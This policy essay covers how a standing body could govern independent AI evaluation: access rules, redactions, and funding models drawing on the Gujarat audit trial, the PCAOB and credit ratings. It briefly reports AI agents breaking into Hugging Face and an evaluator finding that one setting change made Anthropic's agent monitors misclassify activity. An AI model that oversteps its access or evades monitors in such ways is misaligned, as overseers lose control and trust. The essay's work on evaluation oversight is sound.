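The policymaker guide to Evaluation Cards gives officials sentences they can safely use. For example, they can state what share of a model's results has full documentation and what share comes from independent evaluators, as of a given date. They can also state that the collection contains no reported safety evaluations for a model. The EvalEval Coalition warns them not to treat a missing value as a low score or the absence of a result as evidence of safety.

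This wording is careful, and Cochrane's mask summary would have benefited from a similar list of permitted and forbidden claims. But it concerns the documentation, and the labour ministry wants to know about the system. In the guide's example, 14 of a model's 39 results (36 per cent) are fully documented. An official can learn from this how hard it would be to check the results, but not how many claimants the system would wrongly flag. The guide also treats an undisclosed detail as "a claim intentionally not made". That is too harsh, since many blanks in Evaluation Cards exist only because nobody has yet compiled a description of the benchmark.

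The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation, published a long report and a separate summary, as climate assessments do. It asked 16 experts from computer science, the social sciences and the humanities what makes an AI audit effective and trustworthy. They concluded that current audits rarely involve independent auditors, provide sufficient evidence or account for global impacts. The summary, *Recommendations for a Global AI Auditing Framework* (IPIE, 2024), is dated December 2024, and the full report, *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (IPIE, 2025), is dated February 2025. If those dates are right, policymakers had the conclusions for about two months before they could check the reasoning. A standing body should publish the summary and the full report on the same day.

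### When to recommend

IPIE's summary includes recommendations, while Cochrane tells its writers not to recommend for or against a treatment. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) exists largely to make recommendations. Its committees start with reviews of the evidence, weigh benefits against harms and costs, consult the public, and then advise the health service. In its guidelines, "offer" marks a stronger recommendation than "consider". If NICE recommends a drug after a formal appraisal, the health service in England normally has to fund it.

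NICE can do this because it advises one health service, knows roughly what treatments cost there, and has a public mandate to make the trade-offs. Cochrane's readers live all over the world, and a treatment worth its price in one country may not be in another. A body that summarises AI evaluations is usually closer to Cochrane's position. It may know how often a system wrongly flags honest claimants, but not how many caseworkers a ministry has to check the flags or how long a claimant there can manage without money.

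One argument for including recommendations is that officials have to make a decision, and if nobody else advises them, the developer's sales staff will. The Canadian trial offers a little support for including them. Departments that were emailed summaries with recommendations, but were not given the adviser, adopted more policies. However, the trial did not compare summaries with and without recommendations, so something else about the emails may explain the result.

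A body should not make a recommendation when the answer depends on costs or values that differ between its readers, or when the evidence is so uncertain that the advice would rest mostly on the writer's caution. It can make one when a particular buyer asks for it, states its options and costs, and remains responsible for the choice. Even then, the body should put the advice in a separate document, so that readers who reject it can still use the findings.

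A conditional statement often gives officials most of what they need. In the earlier example of the delayed chatbot, the body could write that a month's delay is worth its cost if the ministry thinks the chance of a serious fault is above 5 per cent. Anyone who disagrees with the assumed loss of €2 million can recalculate the threshold with another figure.

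## Access to evidence and the right to publish

A well-written summary can still mislead if the company being assessed chose the evidence behind it. A body that sees only that evidence can check whether the company's claims are consistent with it, but not whether they are true. If the developer in the earlier example files only the best of its nine scores, with a genuine log of that run, a checker who compares the entry with the log will find no contradiction. The checker would need a log of all nine runs to discover the problem.

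### What each job needs to see

| Job | Records the body needs | What it could miss without them |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping evaluation standards | Test items, answers to each item, incident records | A wrong answer key, or a kind of failure that no test covers |
| Checking registry entries | Complete run logs, exact model version and settings | Undisclosed attempts, or a score from another version |
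| Summarising evidence | Unpublished results, and deployment data such as appeals | A system that does well in tests and badly in use |

Information about what happens in use is mostly with the organisations that deploy a system rather than its developer, and often nobody collects it, as Kalkar and colleagues point out. The labour ministry would know how many claimants appealed, but not how often caseworkers overruled the system, unless it had told them to record this. It might also be reluctant to hand over records of payments it had wrongly stopped, so rules on access have to cover deployers too.

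Documents are a poor substitute for observing a system in operation. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that documentation describes the intended design rather than how a system operates.

### Evaluators inside the companies

*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work at a developer, usually in its offices, with roughly the same access as its staff. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that third-party evaluators mostly had the same access as the public, except in a few pilots.

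*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR carried out the first embedded assessment that March. One employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the software that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. Changing a single setting made the software misclassify what an agent was doing, so the monitors would probably have missed the agent's activity. An outsider who could only send questions to the model would have had almost no chance of finding this flaw.

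The second assessment came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They noticed gaps in the transcripts and asked for more, but they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Because there was so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

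In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised similar access to independent evaluators. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

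SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there, which is a fair description of a voluntary arrangement. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic also declined that September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, so a company can evidently choose which evaluators to accept.

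Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will try to provoke harmful behaviour in models, assess their alignment (whether they behave as intended) and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

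### The Forum's five conditions

On the same day, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed some minimum terms in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want every frontier company to embed evaluators on these conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
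2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them disclose where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may ask for redactions only within a fixed time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
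4. The company doesn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for example by suing them, and their funding is secure even if they publish such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and rooms as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff alone. Sensitive data about customers and other third parties can be exempt.

Accenture seems to fail the first condition. Anthropic is paying for the evaluations, and Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

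The letter's signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, but also the heads of several evaluation organisations, which stand to gain work and influence if companies agree. The letter's conditions are still useful because most are specific enough for an outsider to check. The letter isn't binding, and its signatories want someone to standardise and enforce such terms. They cite AEF-1, a standard that sets terms for credible evaluations, and link to early uses of it by Transluce, METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

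Anthropic met some of these conditions on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced staff-like access for a METR team, which would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company could not veto the conclusions of METR's six-person team. It could still require some redactions, as EconoTimes noted in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

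### What companies want to protect

The Frontier Model Forum's members want assessors to prove they can keep information safe before receiving it, and then to get only "the minimum information necessary". The Forum particularly wants to protect training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards.

The worry about security is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which covered only public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Embedding evaluators reduces this risk because they can work on the company's devices in supervised rooms, and the company doesn't have to send access credentials over the internet.

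Trade secrets are harder to protect from an evaluator who works in the developer's building and may overhear a conversation about next year's model. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and making them wait before they can join a competitor. Certain senior American bank examiners can't accept paid work from a bank they supervised until a year after leaving their agency. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

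Some details are dangerous no matter who has them. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, its contribution to the evaluation network's advice, recommends withholding test data about weapons, methods for defeating safeguards, and a large part of any test set that developers could train on. Evaluators can instead publish how they built and validated the data, perhaps with some invented examples. An evaluator of the ministry's chatbot could then leave out instructions for forging a payslip but still report that the chatbot helped with 44 of 200 harmful requests.

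Both sides accept vetting, confidentiality agreements and some redaction, but they disagree about how much access to start from. The Frontier Model Forum starts with the minimum an assessor needs, while Charnock and colleagues start with what comparable employees can see and want the company to give a reason for each refusal. The second approach is better for a standing body, because evaluators can't ask for a record they don't know exists. For example, METR could hardly have known to ask for the faulty setting in Anthropic's monitoring.

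Companies also worry about lawsuits and bad publicity. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a developer could face a similar order. Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept this risk, since the purpose of an assessment is to find problems. But they mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. A standing body should refuse such clauses, because a developer would be most likely to use one after a bad result.

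### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the open letter would allow, but METR could state that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them.

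METR freely shared its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could argue that even the letter's narrower rule permits this, since the rule allows redactions to protect intellectual property. Somebody outside the company therefore needs to apply any rule about redactions.

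METR's access was still valuable. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers couldn't have learned from the public version how close the private estimate was to 2.

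METR has also published unfavourable findings, concluding in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research (METR, 2026). An evaluator can also judge whether a company's redactions are justified. METR (2025) read an earlier Anthropic report with and without its redactions and found them justified on balance. Readers then have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust the company's.

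Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted November report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that keeping information from competitors doesn't rule out sharing it confidentially with a committee, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

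Byrne is right that publication and confidential disclosure are different. Anthropic could reasonably doubt whether a committee of politicians can keep a technical secret, but this objection would be much weaker against a standing body with vetted staff and secure rooms. It could read the full report, check that the conclusions follow from the evidence, and rule on each redaction. It could also set an expiry date for commercial redactions, since a training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in a year.

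### Who gets which version

Kalkar and colleagues propose several versions of each evaluation's findings:

| Recipient | What they get |
|---|---|
| The assessed company and the authority that oversees evaluators | The full report and records, including confidential material |
| The relevant regulator or court | The same, if the company has to correct something |
| Arbitrators and expert panels | The parts that concern their case |
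| A developer and a deployer whose information the evaluator combined | Findings about their own system and duties, without each other's secrets |
| Certifiers, standards bodies, institutions that validate methods, and policymakers | Anonymous results combined from many evaluations |
| The public | What the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations |

Under this scheme, the labour ministry would learn how often the system wrongly flags claimants in its own offices, which is most of what it needs to know, but not how the developer trained it.

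The public version contains too little, though. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports with supporting evidence at least every quarter, and the open letter also calls for the release of evidence. Byrne's committee would presumably count as policymakers and get only anonymous totals. Totals wouldn't be enough for a standing body either, because it can't repair a test without seeing the faulty items. The body should have the full records for the tests it maintains and the entries it checks, and evaluators should publish everything unless someone has a specific reason to withhold it.

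Kalkar and colleagues propose separate processes for disputes about access and disputes about findings. A company that objects to a request for information has to offer an alternative, and if the two sides can't agree, an impartial arbitration authority makes a binding decision. A company that disputes a finding can give its reasons or fix the fault, and the evaluator then retests the system. Technical disagreements go to a panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work, and any that remain unresolved stay visible in the record.

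These procedures may be too slow for an urgent danger. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body and, if that fails, to a government body.

### Europe's rule for vetted researchers

Anthropic and OpenAI opened their offices by choice. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act creates a legal duty to give researchers data, but it covers very large online platforms and search engines, not AI developers as such. A national regulator vets researchers who want to study the risks these services pose to society, and requests the data from the company on their behalf.

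The researchers must show that the data and the time they ask for are necessary and proportionate to their purpose. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it has to offer an alternative. It has 15 days to object, and the regulator has another 15 to decide. Under the act, researchers could also work with sensitive data in controlled environments called "data vaults".

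The duty to offer an alternative is the part most worth copying for AI. Suppose an evaluator asks for a year of decisions by the benefit-claims system, and the developer objects that the files contain claimants' bank details. A random sample of 5,000 decisions without those details would probably be enough, as long as the evaluator draws the sample. A table of averages from the developer would not be enough, because the evaluator could only check that the averages agree with each other.

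For AI, 30 days would be too long for a dispute or for posting results in a registry. Article 40 also handles access one request at a time, while a standing body needs routine access to the same kinds of records. Researchers could first apply under the detailed rules in late October 2025, so a standing body should borrow the procedure's structure without assuming that it works well in practice.

### When the evidence is insufficient

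Even with good rules, some records will be missing. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to separate what passed, what failed and what they couldn't assess, and to be free to conclude that the evidence is insufficient.

If an evaluator must pass every system in which it finds no serious fault, developers have an incentive to withhold data. Suppose 3 in 10 developers have logs that would reveal such a fault. A developer that hands over its logs without having studied them has a 30 per cent chance of failing, while one that withholds them can't fail because of what they contain.

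Adding an "insufficient evidence" rating changes this only if the rating has consequences. If the ministry's tender treats it like a failure, a developer gains nothing by hiding its logs. If the ministry is more lenient, the three developers with bad logs will still hide them, but the other seven have a reason to hand theirs over, and buyers will soon become suspicious of any developer that doesn't.

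This can be unfair to a small supplier that never kept the logs. The evaluator should therefore state whether the records never existed, whether the supplier had a good reason to withhold them, or whether it simply refused. The ministry can't rely on the system in any of these cases, but it could give the small supplier three months to collect the data and exclude a supplier that refused.

Evaluators could also misuse the option to avoid an unpopular verdict, or to punish a company for rejecting an unreasonable request. They should have to name the missing record, explain which conclusion depends on it and show that they asked for it in time. The company could then hand over the record or take the matter to the arbitrator.

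## Who pays, and who chooses the evaluator

An evaluator with full access and the right to publish may still soften a bad finding if the company can hire somebody else next year. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial with factories in India, where auditors reported far fewer false readings when the factory no longer chose and paid them.

### A trial with 473 factories

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's pollution on three visits and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

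Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the rules in 2009 and 2010 for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random:

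- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced and remeasured a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

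The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had a sample of these plants rechecked without telling the auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. For dust and soot, they reported 73 per cent of plants as just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it. When the plants were rechecked, only 19 per cent were in that range and 59 per cent were above the limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the result.

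Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water and among the dirtiest plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. But a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and the effect falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit also hardly changed.

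The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was below one and a half times the limit. Only the dirtiest plants therefore had much to fear from an honest report. Similarly, an honest AI evaluation would have little effect on a developer whose customers buy the system anyway.

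### What the trial cannot separate

Assignment, pay and rechecks changed together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the three depend on each other. An auditor could take the higher pay without doing better work if nobody rechecked the readings. With rechecks alone, plants could still look for a lenient auditor, and random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the work.

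Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. This timing is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus, and something else may have changed at the same time.

The trial didn't test pooled funding without reruns of evaluators' tests, so it doesn't show that a standing body could make AI evaluators honest just by pooling the money.

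The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a "very bad, even disingenuous" baseline, because auditors whom factories choose and pay will obviously do worse than independent ones. Some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small building works. This is a fair reason to find the result less surprising, but AI has much the same baseline today. The six companies in the White House accord will each hire their own external auditor, as Stan reported. The incentive is the same in AI as in Gujarat, though false reports are probably rarer in AI because there are few evaluators and many people read their work.

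Gujarat changed its system in 2015. According to J-PAL, plants now pay a fixed price and software assigns their auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence who audits which plant. The researchers tentatively estimate that the version tested in the trial cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

A pollution auditor needs about a day per visit, while an AI evaluator may need weeks to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year for audits that require this kind of initial learning. A standing body could assign an evaluator to a developer for three years and then rotate, though the longer assignment would make their relationship somewhat closer.

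### Credit ratings and the argument from reputation

When the assessed party chooses and pays its assessor, the arrangement is called *issuer-pays*, a term from the credit rating business. A bank that issues a security pays an agency to rate how likely investors are to get their money back. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before 2008, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another that would give it. Securities built on risky mortgages got top ratings, investors relied on those ratings, and the securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

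Shopping around for an evaluator inflates ratings even if every evaluator is honest, because the most favourable result tends to be partly due to chance. If three evaluators estimate how often the benefit-claims system flags honest claimants, and the developer publishes only the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about 0.85 standard errors too low on average.

Evidence also suggests that assessors favour their clients. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

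Defenders of issuer-pays usually argue that raters have to protect their reputations. A rating is worth buying only if investors believe it, so an agency known for selling top grades would soon lose its customers. In *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, makes a similar argument about AI. It expects competition between IVOs to drive "a race to the top on evaluations". Even in Gujarat, the researchers found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

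Whether reputation is enough depends on how likely somebody is to discover a lenient report. Softening a report pays if

G > q × V

where G is what the evaluator gains by keeping the client, q is the probability of exposure, and V is the future business it would then lose. If the contract is worth $5 million and exposure would cost $50 million, leniency pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 10 per cent. A bond that defaults eventually exposes a bad rating. An AI developer may replace its model within months, before anyone notices that the evaluation was wrong. Random reruns would help because they raise q, so they make the argument from reputation stronger.

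An evaluator's loss of reputation can also come too late to protect people. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) say in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud. Andersen lost its reputation only after Enron's employees had lost their jobs and pensions.

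Evaluators compete to give whoever hires them what they want. If the ministry chooses the evaluator, evaluators have a reason to compete on accuracy, whereas a developer may prefer a quick and friendly report. In a comment quoted in NTIA's *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that AI providers may be reluctant to hire rigorous auditors. Duflo and colleagues add that, without regulatory oversight, reporting in the United States has not stayed reliable even in markets with very few firms. The rating agencies had decades of reputation to protect before 2008 and still issued unreliable ratings, so reputation seems useful alongside independent assignment but unlikely to replace it.

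### How existing bodies raise their money

A standing body needs money for its own staff as well as for the evaluators it assigns. The PCAOB, which oversees American auditors, gets most of its income from a compulsory fee. For listed companies, the U.S. Code's *Title 15 Commerce and Trade* sets out the formula:

fee = budget × firm's size ÷ total size of all firms

"Budget" here means the part that listed companies must cover, and "size" means a company's average stock market value over the previous 12 months. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, must approve the total fee, which can't exceed the PCAOB's recoverable expenses (SEC, 2024). For 2026 the fee is $306.0 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers pay the rest, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*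 (2026). A company with 1 per cent of the total market value would pay about $2.8 million.

No company can punish the PCAOB by withholding this money, but the government can still reduce it. The 2026 fee is 18.4 per cent lower than the year before. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, as saying that the fee "functions as a tax" on public companies. According to the SEC, federal budget rules also make the PCAOB set aside 5.7 per cent of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million. The amount it set aside in 2025 became available again a year later.

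The fee pays only for the overseer. Listed companies still choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, so copying the PCAOB would give AI an independent standing body but leave the evaluators dependent on their clients. American drug regulation goes further. Kalkar and colleagues note that since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's review of their trials, and the FDA decides whether the drug is safe.

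The formula would also need a different measure of company size for AI. A private developer has no daily share price, and much of Google's market value comes from advertising. Spending on AI development or revenue from AI would fit better. But companies would then have a reason to record AI costs under another heading, and somebody would have to audit the figures.

The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution harms health. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, and both work independently of the sponsors and of each other. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two studies that had linked fine particles to early deaths. Industry groups had disputed the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them. One case can't prove that the structure always works,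 but an institute controlled by its industry sponsors would have avoided such a result.

For AI, a government and the developers could each pay half of the body's budget. One committee would decide which evaluations to fund, and another, with different members, would judge the findings. Having two sponsors would make the body less vulnerable to the displeasure of either one, but both may want the same finding, for example when a government has promised voters that a national AI company is safe.

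Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust. The company first committed $130 million over six years and can't take back money it has paid in. The trust also holds the board members' contracts, and nobody can end one early without the trustees' consent. But Kalkar and colleagues note that the board depends entirely on Meta for further payments. Its independence therefore weakens as the money runs out. A standing body could reduce this problem by requiring each payment at least three years before it needs the money, so that a funder angered by a report couldn't cut its funding for the next three years.

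Philanthropic funding frees evaluators from relying on the companies, but may leave them dependent on a few donors. Koivula and Tlaie consider this funding unpredictable and too small for the job. Donors also have opinions about AI. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has funded a lot of work on AI risk. If most evaluators rely on the same donor, they may all look for the same risks and neglect others, such as wrongly stopped benefit payments, even if each finding is correct.

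Many standards bodies, including ISO, sell their documents. Thousands of buyers each pay a little, so none can threaten the budget. But at $200 a copy, a body would have to sell 200,000 copies a year to raise $40 million, and the claimants' charity and many researchers could not afford them. Selling standards also gives a body a reason to publish new editions often, even when the tests don't need changing. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the Commission had been wrong to refuse free access to four harmonised standards, because such standards form part of EU law. Publishing AI evaluation standards for free is worth more than the income from selling them, because outsiders find many of the mistakes.

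### When the largest payer leaves

Suppose the standing body has a budget of $40 million a year and six firms fund it according to their size. The largest, firm A, pays 40 per cent.

| Firm | Share of total size | Fee | Fee if A leaves and the others fill the gap | Fee if no firm may pay over 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $16.0m | none | $10.0m |
| B | 20% | $8.0m | $13.3m | $10.0m |
| C | 15% | $6.0m | $10.0m | $7.5m |
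| D | 10% | $4.0m | $6.7m | $5.0m |
| E | 10% | $4.0m | $6.7m | $5.0m |
| F | 5% | $2.0m | $3.3m | $2.5m |

Under a voluntary fee, A can leave after a critical report and withdraw its $16 million, enough to pay for 64 employees at $250,000 each. The body can then dismiss those employees or ask the other five firms to pay two-thirds more. If B refuses and leaves too, the remaining four would have to pay two and a half times their original fees, and they would probably start to consider leaving as well.

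The body's managers know before they publish that one paragraph could lead company A to withdraw its funding, which is 40 per cent of the budget, and they may soften the paragraph even if A never contacts them.

Under a compulsory fee, A owes the $16 million even if it dislikes the report. If A refused to pay, the body could take it to court and draw on a reserve in the meantime, which would cover a full year of A's fees if it held $16 million. A could escape the fee only by giving up the business that the law covers. The formula would then divide A's share among the other payers, so the body would lose no money, though it might have less work.

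A compulsory fee prevents any one of the six firms from withdrawing its funding privately. The firms can still lobby together for a smaller budget or a weaker law, but a campaign to change a law is much easier for outsiders to notice than one firm's decision not to renew a payment.

Where no such law exists, the body can limit A's influence. Capping each firm's share at 25 per cent of the budget would reduce A's payment to $10 million, though every other firm would pay a quarter more. If a government paid half the budget, as in the Health Effects Institute's model, A would contribute only $8 million, a fifth of the total. The body could also require two years' notice before a firm stops paying. A would still have influence under these measures, but it would have less money to withdraw and would have to wait before withdrawing it.

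### Three proposals for AI

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published the day before the White House accord, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would license auditors and assign them to developers. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them with government involvement, and act as a neutral intermediary between them and the developers. An industry fee would fund the auditors, and developers could opt in.

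Kalkar and colleagues want the fee to be compulsory. A fund administrator would collect it from the companies and use it to select, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither companies nor evaluators would help run the fund, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees. Fees would rise with the workload and complexity of each assessment. Organisations that deploy AI would start paying later, as the market grows to include them, and the labour ministry might eventually be one of them.

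The fund would assign work as follows:

1. Evaluators bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation.
2. A committee with fixed terms and rules on conflicts of interest checks each plan for technical quality, security, expertise and staffing.
3. It compares prices only among the bids that pass.
4. If several evaluators qualify, they take turns or compete under published rules.
5. The company can object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or missing qualifications, but can't pick a replacement.
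6. The fund pays in stages, for example when the evaluator finishes collecting data and when it delivers the final assessment.

Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults, which is compatible with Gujarat's bonus for agreement with a recheck. Kalkar and colleagues also want a protected reserve to pay for repeat evaluations, which neither the funders nor the original evaluator could block. This is the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's rechecks, but the fund would release the money only when documented risks or evidence justified it. Separate quality reviews would include some randomly selected evaluations. Fully rerunning a random share of evaluations, perhaps one in ten, would be a better deterrent because no evaluator could predict which ones would be repeated.

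The weak point of step 3 is price competition, which in Gujarat pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it. Fixing a price for each type of evaluation and choosing at random among qualified bidders would remove the temptation to skimp on the work. But random choice needs a reasonable number of candidates, and some specialised tests may have only one or two.

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a voluntary AI Assessment Fund in July 2025. Each leading company would contribute, for example, 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated at $10 million to $50 million per company. Six companies would raise $60 million to $300 million a year, more than enough for the body in the example above. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. An independent non-profit would run it, but the Frontier Model Forum, the developers'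 own association, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. This would get the fund started quickly, but the association could shape the rules before anyone else had a say.

| Arrangement | Who sets the fee | Who assigns the evaluator | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company and its auditor | The company | Any company |
| Federation of American Scientists | An industry fee scheme | The clearinghouse | Any company, since joining is optional |
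| Kalkar and colleagues | The fund, with public approval | The fund's committee | No company that the law covers |
| Koivula and Tlaie | A share of AI spending | The fund | Any company |
| PCAOB, for comparison | A legal formula, with SEC approval | The audited company | No listed company |

All three proposals take the choice of evaluator away from the company, but only Kalkar and colleagues' proposal would also stop the company from leaving the scheme. The case for a voluntary scheme is that it can begin without a law, and it could last if companies had enough to lose by leaving. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom favours an opt-in market and expects companies to join for "a trusted signal" and greater legal clarity. Insurers could also charge more to cover unassessed systems, and large buyers could refuse to buy them. But these incentives would have to outweigh the risk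 of a bad report, which is greatest for developers with poor systems. A voluntary scheme could therefore assess mainly companies with better systems.

The labour ministry doesn't have to wait for any of these schemes. Kalkar and colleagues report that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. The ministry could write a similar rule into its tender, under which it chooses the evaluator at random from a list and every bidder pays the same fixed price into an account the ministry controls. Before the purchase, when officials want to know about faults, this should work well. A few years later, a fault would embarrass the officials who bought the system, so somebody outside the ministry should choose the evaluator.

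### Free credits and a late disclosure

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers and helps to write standards for them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, co-founded it. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported in January that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff for two years. The standing body in the example above would cost about six times as much per year.

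AVERI names no frontier developer among its donors, and no donor provides a majority of its money, according to Brundage in *The Launch of AVERI*. But AVERI discloses that some of its money comes from current and former non-executive employees of frontier companies, who may have a personal stake in those companies. Another disclosed donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance and writes standards that audits could check, so it has an interest in a market for audits.

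Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also offered AVERI credits for using their models. Credits are less worrying than cash because they can't be used to pay salaries, and an organisation that develops audit tools has to run models. But a developer can stop providing credits, so an evaluator that would otherwise spend $1 million a year on model access has a financial reason to stay on good terms with the developer. A standing body should therefore publish the value of any credits it receives and keep enough cash to replace them.

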